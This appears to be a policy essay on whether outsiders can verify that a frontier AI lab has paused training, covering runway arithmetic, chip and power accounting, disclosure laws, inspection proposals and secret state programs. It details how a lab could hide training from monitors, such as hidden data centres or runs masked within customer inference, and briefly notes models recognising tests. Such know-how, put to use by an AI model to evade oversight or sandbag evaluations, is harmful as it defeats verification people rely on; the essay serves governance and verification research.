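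Anthropic's reasoning also makes it harder to learn anything from a lab that doesn't pause. If a cautious lab believes that stopping alone would make the world less safe, it won't stop even if it would lose little by doing so. Outsiders would then see both cautious and indifferent labs keep training.

### Giving up chips

To send a costly signal that it has paused training, a lab would have to give up something it needs for training, most obviously computing capacity. Suppose a lab switches off its training chips for six months and lets inspectors confirm that they stay off. In this invented example, the lab could have earned $100 million a month by renting the chips out, and replacing them would cost $500 million a month. If the lab has really paused, it loses only the rental income, or $600 million. If it secretly keeps training at the same scale, it must also pay $3 billion for replacement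 chips, which brings the total to $3.6 billion. A lab that has paused can therefore afford the signal much more easily than one that is pretending.

OpenAI's shift of computing capacity from Astra to other models in August would not have sent this signal, because most of the chips stayed in use. A lab could send it while still running its chips for customers, but inspectors would need a reliable way to tell that work from training. Accounting for chips in data centres, an example from the CSET study, would help. The lab would pay for the accounting month after month, and a lab that was secretly training would also continually risk exposure.

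The signal would fail if the lab already had a hidden data centre, because it could switch off the known one and keep training in the hidden one at little more cost than if it had really paused.

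## How long a company can keep developing without new products

A lab that trains models in a hidden data centre still has to pay for the chips, the electricity and the staff. Outsiders might not need to find the data centre if the company can't afford to run it for long. The argument goes as follows:

1. Frontier development costs more than a company can pay out of its reserves for long.
2. The rest of the money has to come from customers or investors.
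3. Customers and investors both want new products.
4. A company that develops in secret for long therefore runs out of money.

Even if all of this is true, it only limits how long secret work can last. A rival deciding whether to trust a silent lab needs to know whether the limit is six months or six years.

### Calculating the runway

A company's runway is how long it can keep spending before its money runs out:

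runway = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Suppose a lab has $40 billion in cash, spends $6 billion a month and earns $4 billion a month. It loses $2 billion a month, so its cash will last 20 months. If it stopped selling anything, it would lose $6 billion a month and run out in less than seven months.

A lab that hides its new models would probably fall somewhere in between, because it could keep selling its old ones while customers gradually left for better products. If income fell by 10% a month, the lab would earn $3.6 billion in the first month and only $1.4 billion in the tenth, and its cash would last about 11 months. How long the cash lasts depends heavily on how quickly customers leave, which is harder to estimate than how much cash a company has.

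A lab that has paused also has no new products, but it can spend less. If this lab rented out its training chips for $1.5 billion a month, its money would last 80 months with steady sales, or about 15 months if sales fell by 10% a month. If a lab goes without new products for longer than it could have afforded to keep training, its survival is some evidence that it paused. Outsiders can use this evidence only if they know roughly how much money the lab had and are confident that it hasn't found more.

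### Anthropic's and OpenAI's money

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for July to September. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line.

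Anthropic was spending about $5.8 billion a month and earning almost as much. Dividing its reserves by the difference gives a runway of more than 60 years. This understates its position, because $2 billion of the quarter's expenses were non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, Anthropic's income exceeded its expenses, so at that rate its reserves would not run out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

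Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's headline $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

The share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic planned to sell about 97% of the shares in the offering, and existing shareholders the rest, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated 17 November 2026. If the final split was the same, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees.

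OpenAI's finances are less clear. It filed for a share offering in June, but the filing is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the offering in 2027. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. 赵颖 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with assets of just over $50 billion, nearly half of them cash, and raised $122 billion early in 2026. The cash and the new funding come to about $147 billion, if investors have paid the full amount in cash.

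The table applies the formula to these figures. It uses operating expenses to approximate cash spending, although they omit some upfront spending on buildings and equipment.

| Runway in months | Income holds | Income falls 10% a month | No income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lab | 20 | 11 | Under 7 |
| Anthropic, end of September 2026 | No limit | 34 | 25 |
| Anthropic, with the share sale | No limit | 47 | 39 |
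| OpenAI, at 2025 rates | 84 | 55 | 52 |

The figures for OpenAI are probably too high because its costs are growing fast, from about $12.5 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025. If costs grow at the same rate in 2026, OpenAI will spend about $7.7 billion a month, and without income its money would last about 19 months instead of 52. However, 赵颖 reports that OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was about $8 billion after removing items such as share-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft, compared with $20.9 billion in the accounts.

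Anthropic's spending is also growing, with operating expenses up 65% in a single quarter. If they rose by 10% a month and the company had no income, its reserves would last about 16 months instead of 39. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its reserves would cover only a quarter of that.

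However, a lab with no customers to serve could cut its spending. Anthropic paid $5 billion in the third quarter for computing capacity rented on short notice at high prices. If it gave up that capacity, its reserves would last about 54 months without income, though it would have fewer chips for research.

Reserves can therefore pay for one to four years of frontier development, depending mostly on how much more computing power the lab wants. This supports the first premise if "for long" means a decade, but it offers little reassurance to a rival worried about the next year or two.

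A long pause would probably reduce the research spending in a listed company's published accounts, while covert training would not. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. If it had stopped all of that spending and kept its revenue, its operating loss would have shrunk from $20.9 billion to $1.7 billion. In practice it would have saved less, because it would still have had to pay many of its researchers and honour its computing contracts.

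### A few months to earn the money back

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks labs can't afford even short delays. Willison (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Ball criticised the US government for restricting new models. Ball wrote that labs earn back a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after its release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves less time to sell the model at higher margins.

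Suppose a lab's new model would earn $1 billion in its first month on sale and 20% less each month after that, or about $5 billion in total. If the lab releases it three months late and rivals release theirs on schedule, the lab loses the three best months, worth $2.4 billion, or nearly half the total. If the lab never releases the model, it loses all $5 billion and has to pay for the training with other money.

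Anthropic's accounts suggest that income falls more slowly than this. Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue, and growth in usage added many times that amount. But Anthropic was releasing new models throughout, so the figure doesn't show how quickly customers would have left if the releases had stopped.

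Customers do seem to react to better products elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and partly to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Still, revenue kept growing quickly during what he considers a rough patch. A 10% monthly fall in revenue is a reasonable guess for a lab that stops releasing products while its rivals continue, but no frontier lab has yet done this.

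Ball's argument is also mainly about profit. A lab that releases a model late earns less from it and may have trouble justifying the next data centre to investors, but it can keep operating while its reserves last. For a company with two years' reserves, a late release could be worthwhile if secrecy offered enough in return.

### Older models that pay for newer ones

Anthropic has shown that a lab can hold back its best model and still make money. From April to June 2026, it had $11.6 billion in revenue and an operating profit of $974 million. Ordinary customers could buy a Mythos-class model for only about three days of that quarter, so even counting sales to selected partners, most of the revenue must have come from weaker models.

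Some of those weaker models were new, so a lab can hide its most advanced work even if customers want new products.

A lab could hold back each new model for nine months and keep doing so for years, because customers would still see regular improvements and the models would have to compete only with what rivals were selling. A lab that was a year ahead of everyone else would still have the best product on the market. If it was only three months ahead, it would be selling models six months behind its competitors', and its income would probably start to fall.

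A lab's lead determines how much development it can fund this way. Outsiders would have trouble measuring that lead because the hidden models make it large. A lab with a small lead could also keep its products competitive by distilling them from its hidden model.

The argument that a lab will run out of money without new products is much stronger for a lab that stops selling new models altogether than for one that withholds only its best models. The second lab can still sell its other new models, so it may be able to withhold the best ones indefinitely.

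### Google and Meta

Some companies can pay for AI with income from much older businesses. Big Technology describes the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX as "profit-insensitive". Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a net profit of about $100 billion for 2024, and Meta reported $62 billion, after each had paid for its own AI research that year. Alphabet's profit averaged more than $8 billion a month, well above the $5.8 billion a month that Anthropic spent in total in the summer of 2026, including the cost of serving its customers.

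Both companies have increased their spending on data centres since then, so less of the profit may be available for a secret project. Still, neither would have to sell access to a frontier model to keep developing one, because advertising revenue pays for the computing whether or not they release a new model.

Google and Meta do have reasons to release models. If rivals had better AI products, people might use Google's search engine less, which would eventually reduce its advertising income. Shareholders might also object to spending tens of billions of dollars without visible results. But the founders of both companies hold special shares that give them most of the votes, so other shareholders would have trouble forcing a change. The second premise, that the money has to come from customers or investors, is still true of these companies, but their customers are paying for something other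 than AI models.

### Funding without a product

Investors sometimes fund research for years without asking for a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余杨, 2026) reports that he planned to release nothing before building a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distract the company.

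Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months and had raised $7 billion by July 2026 (智东西, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, 2026). It had no revenue and no plans to sell a product soon. The chip maker Nvidia bought a stake that July, reportedly for $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

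Before investing in Safe Superintelligence, Nvidia received what 余杨 calls rare access to the company's confidential research. A private demonstration can give an investor the evidence of progress that the public would get from a product. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, since Safe Superintelligence had mostly used Google's chips and would now use Nvidia's.

But these sums are small compared with what the largest labs spend. The $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in two years would have covered Anthropic's operating expenses for 36 days, and Nvidia's reported $5 billion would have covered 26 more. Safe Superintelligence had only a few dozen staff listed on LinkedIn. Investors willing to risk a few billion dollars on a famous scientist's unseen work may not risk $70 billion a year.

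Even Safe Superintelligence could be about to present its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published in August. If so, it will have gone a little over two years without one.

A company that has already raised its money is in a stronger position than one that still needs to raise it. Anthropic's shareholders can't demand their money back if it stops releasing models. They would also struggle to replace its management, because the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Unhappy shareholders could sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money, but that might not matter for years.

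OpenAI may need new money sooner. It doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Its investors therefore have more influence over what it releases, but they may not always want a release. If they had seen a remarkable model in private, they might prefer that the company keep it from competitors.

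### Earning money by using the model

A lab could also use its best model itself instead of selling access to it. If it used the model to build software for sale, as Big Technology suggests, customers would still see new products but would learn less about the model. A lab that wanted to reveal even less could use the model to trade in financial markets.

Trading could more plausibly supplement a lab's sales than replace them. No frontier lab is known to support itself by trading, and the profits required would be very large. Anthropic would need to make about $70 billion a year to cover its expenses at the third-quarter rate. The invented lab, which still earns $4 billion a month from its older models, would need only $24 billion a year to cover the rest of its expenses. Trading profits also tend to shrink as a firm invests more, because its own purchases push prices up.

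A lab earns no income from using a model for its own research, but doing so may reduce the time it needs to reach its goal. The time saved could matter more than a longer runway.

### A decisive advance before the money runs out

A company that expects to need secrecy for only a year needs only enough money to last that year. Suppose its leaders believe they are close to an advance that would put them so far ahead that they could easily win back customers and investors afterwards. They would compare the time they expected to need with the company's runway. If they also feared how rivals and the government would react to a release, they might accept a heavy loss of income to keep the model private.

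Every runway in the table is longer than the fifteen weeks the public waited for a model like Mythos Preview, and all but one are longer than the nine months at the top of Kokotajlo's range. Even the hypothetical lab with no income could pay for more than six months of work.

Nobody knows how long a decisive advance would take, or whether one is possible, but a short runway doesn't eliminate the risk. If a secret project had a 3% chance of success each month, again an invented figure, the invented lab would have about an 18% chance of succeeding before it ran out of money with no income. The chance would be about 28% if income fell by 10% a month and about 46% if income stayed steady.

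AI that speeds up research would raise these chances. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace. At twice the pace, a 39-month runway would allow as much progress as 78 months at the old pace. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious possibility in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence about timing. Still, Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

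Faster research might also use more computing and shorten the runway. If Anthropic had no income and its spending rose by 10% a month, its money would last 16 months instead of 39. At twice the old pace, it would make 32 months' worth of progress in that time, less than the 39 it would have made with slower research and flat spending. Doubling the pace produces less total progress if rising costs shorten the runway by more than half. A lab in this position would have a strong reason to keep selling its older models while it worked.

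The company's leaders could also overestimate how close they were to an advance. They might spend two years of reserves without achieving it, then return to the market with whatever they had. Someone using the runway argument would have correctly predicted that return, but a rival that had paused in the meantime would have lost two years.

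## How selling AI helps outsiders confirm a company's pause

A company with a few years' reserves can pay for secret training for longer than a rival would want to wait to confirm a pause. But besides bringing in money, selling AI shows customers, suppliers and regulators part of what the company is doing, so they may be able to confirm a pause well before the reserves run out.

By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Any customer can confirm that pause by checking which models Anthropic sells. But a release pause need not affect training or internal use, which matter more to a rival deciding whether to stop its own training.

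### What customers can find out

Anyone can test a publicly released model, and the results set a lower limit on what its developer can build. If the model solves 70 of 100 hard problems, the developer can build a model that solves at least 70.

Testing a model on sale doesn't set an upper limit on the lab's capabilities. The lab may have a better model that it doesn't sell, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. The model on sale may also be more capable than the tests show, since a better prompt or more computing time might raise its score. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers it infeasible at present to put an upper bound on an AI's capabilities, even if testers retrain the model to bring out hidden skills. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes a low score harder to trust.

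Product tests can provide evidence against a claimed pause but can't confirm one. If a lab says it stopped all training in January, but a model it sells in October can answer questions about events in June without searching the internet, the lab has trained something since January, though perhaps only a small update. A lab could hide such training by leaving recent documents out of the data. A general improvement in ability is harder to interpret, because the lab may be releasing models it finished before the pause.

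Daily users of a model also notice its speed, price and usage limits, which depend partly on how the lab divides its chips. If the lab moved many chips from customers to training, answers might slow down or limits might tighten. But rising demand would have the same effects, and customers might notice no change if the lab had found a way to run the model on fewer chips. Changes in service are therefore weak evidence about training, and almost no evidence about which models the lab's own staff are using.

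Preparing to sell a model can reveal that it exists, as happened when Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos Preview leaked. A lab that keeps a model for its own use doesn't need to draft an announcement that could leak.

### What suppliers and staff know

A lab's suppliers know most about its future capacity. Chip makers know how many chips it has ordered, cloud companies how many it rents, and utilities how much electricity it draws. If a lab cancelled several years of orders, it would probably be planning to train less or be short of money. But a lab that pauses for six months has good reason to keep its orders, since it can use the new chips to serve customers and may have signed contracts that run for years. Orders are therefore better evidence of long-term plans to train larger models than of which training runs are under way this month.

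A firm that sells labs practice tasks for RL might notice a training pause sooner, because a lab that had stopped RL would order fewer new tasks. But orders would also fall if the lab's own models began writing the tasks.

Employees can see training and internal use directly. Scher thinks the people who matter to frontier development plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and some of them move between rival labs. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 500 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is more than 99%. If only 50 know, it is about 40%. Colleagues who share a goal or fear the same lawsuit may not decide independently.

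Former staff can also mislead. A researcher who left in March can't know what the lab did in April, and one who left angry may exaggerate. As AI takes over more research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

Scher still thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He suggests the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme as a model. It offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Protection for AI staff is narrower. Kwon and Casper note that California's law protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and that New York's does not. An engineer who keeps a training cluster running might not be protected in either state.

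### Subtracting the known uses of a lab's chips

An observer could also look for hidden training by adding up what a lab's chips are known to be doing and seeing what is left over. People usually describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, so the calculation is:

unexplained power = total capacity − power used for customers − other known uses

A hypothetical lab has a capacity of 2.0 gigawatts, give or take 0.2. Serving customers takes 1.2 gigawatts, give or take 0.3. Other known uses, such as safety tests and the research that the pause allows, take 0.6 gigawatts, assumed to be exact. That leaves 0.2 gigawatts unexplained.

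If the two errors are independent, they partly offset each other, so the combined margin is the square root of 0.2² + 0.3², or about 0.36 gigawatts. The unexplained power could be anything from zero to 0.56 gigawatts. A hidden training run of 0.3 gigawatts would not stand out, because an observer could easily get a remainder of 0.2 gigawatts with or without it.

| Improvement in measurement | Margin (gigawatts) | Highest plausible unexplained power |
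|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Capacity error halved | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Customer error halved | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Both errors halved | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Better figures on customers help most because the customer estimate has the larger error. But even with both errors halved, the observer can't rule out a hidden run of 0.3 gigawatts. She would also have to find out what accounts for the leftover 0.2 gigawatts. If she confirmed that 0.15 of it was idle chips, the remainder would be 0.05, give or take 0.18, and she could rule out the 0.3-gigawatt run.

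An outsider could estimate a company's computing capacity from electricity meters and chip delivery records, or from satellite images if she had no access to either. To estimate how much of that capacity serves customers, she could start with the company's published revenue and prices, which a company that sells nothing wouldn't have. But large customers get discounts, and some models need much more power per word than others, so this estimate would be rough. To halve the error, she would probably need the company's billing records and measurements of the power each model uses.

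She would also need to know when customers use the models. If their demand peaks at 1.2 gigawatts but averages 0.9, the lab has an average of 0.3 gigawatts free at quieter times, exactly enough for the hidden run. She would miss the run if she assumed that all the chips reserved for customers were always busy.

Another difficulty is that running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is the same kind of work for a chip whether the request comes from a bank or from the lab's researchers. Scher suggests that automated systems could classify a chip's work from signs such as power draw and memory use. These signs may help separate training from inference, but they are much less useful for separating customers' inference from the lab's own. Even training and inference are harder to separate when the lab uses reinforcement learning, because much of the computing goes into having the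 model attempt tasks, which is also inference. To tell whose work a chip is doing, inspectors would need to know who sent the requests or what was in them.

Selling makes a pause harder to confirm in one respect. If a lab had no customers and had stopped all its work, its chips would be idle, and an electricity meter would show it. But the invented lab could hide a training run among its 1.2 gigawatts of legitimate work.

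### Reports that the law requires

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. US state laws mostly require developers to write reports.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public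 records requests, so a rival lab will not see them.

Under SB 53, the public gets a report on a particular model only when the developer deploys it, meaning that the developer makes the model available to a third party. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. A false claim to have paused would break this rule if the company's framework required the pause, but perhaps not if the company had only promised a rival that it would pause.

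Because these duties apply only above a revenue threshold, a lab with no products or revenue, like Safe Superintelligence, would not have to send the internal-use summaries unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. A large lab that sold nothing for a calendar year would be exempt the next year, when outsiders would most want to know what it was doing.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, and companies will need its agreement to use a different schedule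 for their internal-use summaries.

Large developers will also have to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must list names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the regulator will learn who builds frontier models but not which models they build. Fines for failing to report or for false statements go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spends $3 million in less than half an hour at its third-quarter rate. DWT also warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

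Neither state law requires a company to report that a training run has started, stopped or resumed.

The EU's AI Act can apply to a system that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover using AI to speed up work on commercial models. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But the detailed report on a model's capabilities is due when the company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

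Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. First, California and New York require companies to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word, so the rules' scope is unclear. Second, internal systems can change every day, while reports arrive every few months and the company largely decides which changes are important enough to mention. Third, regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data, have no independent way to check them, and can't ask for details of a system they don't know exists.

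### What labs could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose regular disclosures in four categories, which companies could publish or send to regulators under the existing laws.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how internal models differ from public ones |
| Usage | Kinds of tasks; how long models work without human steering |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to get past the safeguards |
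| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access |

A lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to reporting in system cards, partly because those can miss internal work that doesn't lead to a product. Reports on a fixed schedule would also continue if releases stopped.

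They would prioritize four items: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, how the lab watches for and responds to worrying behaviour, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The comparison with public models would help most in judging a silent lab. Anthropic's customers would have learned from it in March 2026 that the company had a much better model than Opus 4.6.

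These disclosures are meant to show whether internal use is safe, so they would be a poor record of a pause. One of them, the share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models, excludes training and is averaged only over the month before the report. A two-week halt to internal use in the first two months of the quarter would not change that figure, and would appear in the report only if the lab listed it separately as a significant change. The share of training changes that experts review could also stay at 80% even if the number of changes fell from a thousand to ten.

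Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would be hard for outsiders to check, but they think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later compare the written record with what happened. This is plausible for ordinary reports on safety measures, but a lab that was secretly training while its rivals had stopped would have a much stronger reason to lie.

### Detectability and verification

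The June essay from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, treats detectability as a weaker standard than verification. Detectability requires only a good chance of noticing a breach, while verification requires enough evidence to be confident that there is none.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab is breaking a pause, and her methods would catch a breach within a year 60% of the time. If she finds nothing all year, she should lower her estimate to about 4%. If her methods would catch 95% of breaches, she could lower it to about 0.6%. A 4% chance of a breach may be too high for a rival that could lose its lead by stopping. But a 60% chance of getting caught might still deter the lab from cheating, particularly if it would lose customers as a result.

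Selling may therefore help more with deterrence than with verification, because a company caught breaking an agreement to pause could lose customers and investors as well as pay fines. How much it would lose is uncertain. Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for dropping its general pledge to pause, though secretly breaking an agreement would be more serious than openly withdrawing a promise.

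Anthropic has offered to pause if other leading developers do. This offer sets the higher standard because it depends on systems for checking that the others have stopped. The essay adds that the labs would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The checking systems, which the Institute says it will help build, don't yet exist, so no rival can meet these conditions today, however convincing its release record.

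The essay also points out that one lab can pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and would mainly change which lab is in front. Anthropic's halt to general releases in November was a unilateral step of this kind, and it did not have to wait for the checking systems.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) supports the warning but thinks the company understates the obstacles. He argues that enforcing a pause would require controlling the chip supply chain and installing physical means of verification, and he notes that the company's essay never mentions China. Both objections concern places where observing a company's products would help little, such as chip factories and data centres in countries that have not joined the agreement.

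### Checking research as well as training

Even during a verified halt to large training runs, labs could keep looking for better methods and use them as soon as the halt ended. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw roughly ten kilowatts, so the 0.36-gigawatt margin in the earlier example could hide about 36,000 such groups. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

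Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers eventually need them because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Some are for labs that have declared themselves to inspectors. Full-time auditors could work inside these labs, as US nuclear inspectors have at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all of a lab's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. This would work only if inspectors could confirm that the system had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it.

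Another proposal addresses covert projects that discover a new training method on a small hidden cluster and would want a much larger one to make full use of it. Inspectors could review the training code on all large known clusters and look for methods that were not public before the agreement. The covert project would then have to do without the world's largest data centres, though it could still use its method in a hidden one.

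*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which governments would track chip production so that only monitored data centres received new chips. It adds that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, inspectors would have to monitor inference too. Otherwise, a lab could stop training and still use its best existing model to prepare the next one. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or confirm that chips ran only approved models.

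Scher is unsure how easy any of this would be. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most research, because a covert project would then need chips but hardly any human experts. Inspectors might ask for short-notice access to a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request such inspections, which the inspected member cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

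### How much still depends on inspection

Few of these methods require the lab to have customers. But selling AI gives inspectors something to check the lab's records against, as Scher notes. If the records show no training since January, a product with knowledge of events in June would contradict them. Inspectors would still need to get access to the records first.

Customers can confirm a pause in general release without inspectors, but they can do almost nothing to confirm a pause in internal use. They might notice after a year or more that a lab's products had stopped improving, but they couldn't tell whether the lab had paused training or was keeping its better models to itself. Employees could tell them, but no one can count on an employee to speak up, and employees could do so even at a company that sells nothing.

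Labs have begun to give outsiders more access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing. They could not veto the public report, but they could remove their own confidential information from it, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without METR telling anyone. Under the same terms, a lab that had broken a pause could withdraw before the inspectors found out. Outsiders could at least notice if a lab that had publicly taken part was missing from the next report.

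*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators lasting access to its safety practices. Permanent access should make it harder for a company to hide problems before a visit. But to confirm a pause, evaluators would also need to see which jobs were running on the company's chips.

Selling may help most by giving governments a way to insist on this access. One penalty Kwon and Casper suggest is barring a company from releasing models until it shows that it follows the rules internally. The US government's order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers, showed how quickly such a restriction can take effect. The threat would be much stronger against a company that needed new revenue within months than against one that could live on its reserves for two years.

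## State programs that never release a product

A government can threaten to bar a company's models from the market only if the company has models to sell. A program inside a defence ministry or an intelligence agency may not sell any. In the purest case, a secret budget pays for everything, there are no customers or investors, and only officials with security clearance ever see the models. Pausing such a program would not delay any product.

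A state program that never releases a product is silent whether it is advancing, stuck, paused or abandoned, so every likelihood ratio in the odds rule is 1. An observer who was 80% sure that the program was working normally should still be 80% sure after ten years of silence.

The public doesn't know whether any state runs a frontier AI program that never releases a product, and might not know even if several did. Some older programs came close to this, and enough is now public about them to show what outsiders could and couldn't find out.

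### Secret cryptography in Britain

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With it, anyone can encrypt a message using a key the recipient has made public, but only the recipient, who holds the matching private key, can read it.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, set out the possibility of public-key encryption in two classified papers in 1970. His colleagues then found practical methods. Schneier (1998) writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Clifford Cocks described what was essentially the RSA system in 1973, and that Malcolm Williamson invented something very close to the method now named after the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in 1974.

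Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea publicly in June 1976 and worked out a practical method that summer. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from the US National Security Agency, describes an internal memo from that October in which an official concluded that the technique was no longer secret. GCHQ nevertheless waited until December 1997 to announce that its staff had found it first. By then academics and companies had developed the published versions into the basis of secure communication on the internet.

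For six years, the state agency GCHQ had an important idea that no outside researcher had published. Nobody could have inferred this from its silence, because GCHQ did not normally publish its cryptographic research. Flerov, by contrast, noticed the missing fission papers because physicists had been publishing them until then.

Diffie eventually suspected that Ellis had invented public-key cryptography before him. In 1982 he took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent it. Ellis, who had already denied being a cryptographer, replied that Diffie had invented it. GCHQ did not confirm Diffie's suspicion for another fifteen years.

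Secrecy may also have kept GCHQ from making much use of the discovery. Schneier argues that its staff had the mathematics but missed its significance, because armies distribute keys through the chain of command and rarely need to communicate securely with strangers. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, contradicts part of this, saying that the cost of distributing keys prompted Ellis to look for an alternative. But he agreed that the method was expensive to run at first and that the internet later made it essential. A state AI program without customers might likewise be slow to learn what its models are good for. This would matter less if the program wanted the models mainly for AI research, since its own researchers would be the users.

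The British case is a better guide to hiding ideas than to hiding frontier training, because three mathematicians could do the work with little equipment. A state could perhaps hide a new training method as easily, but hiding the chips needed to use it would be harder.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project was a secret program of industrial scale. In February 1945 it employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion, according to a memorandum from the under secretary of war to his superior (Patterson, 1945).

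At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other military purposes. In 1944 they asked congressional leaders for $800 million, which went into a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for.

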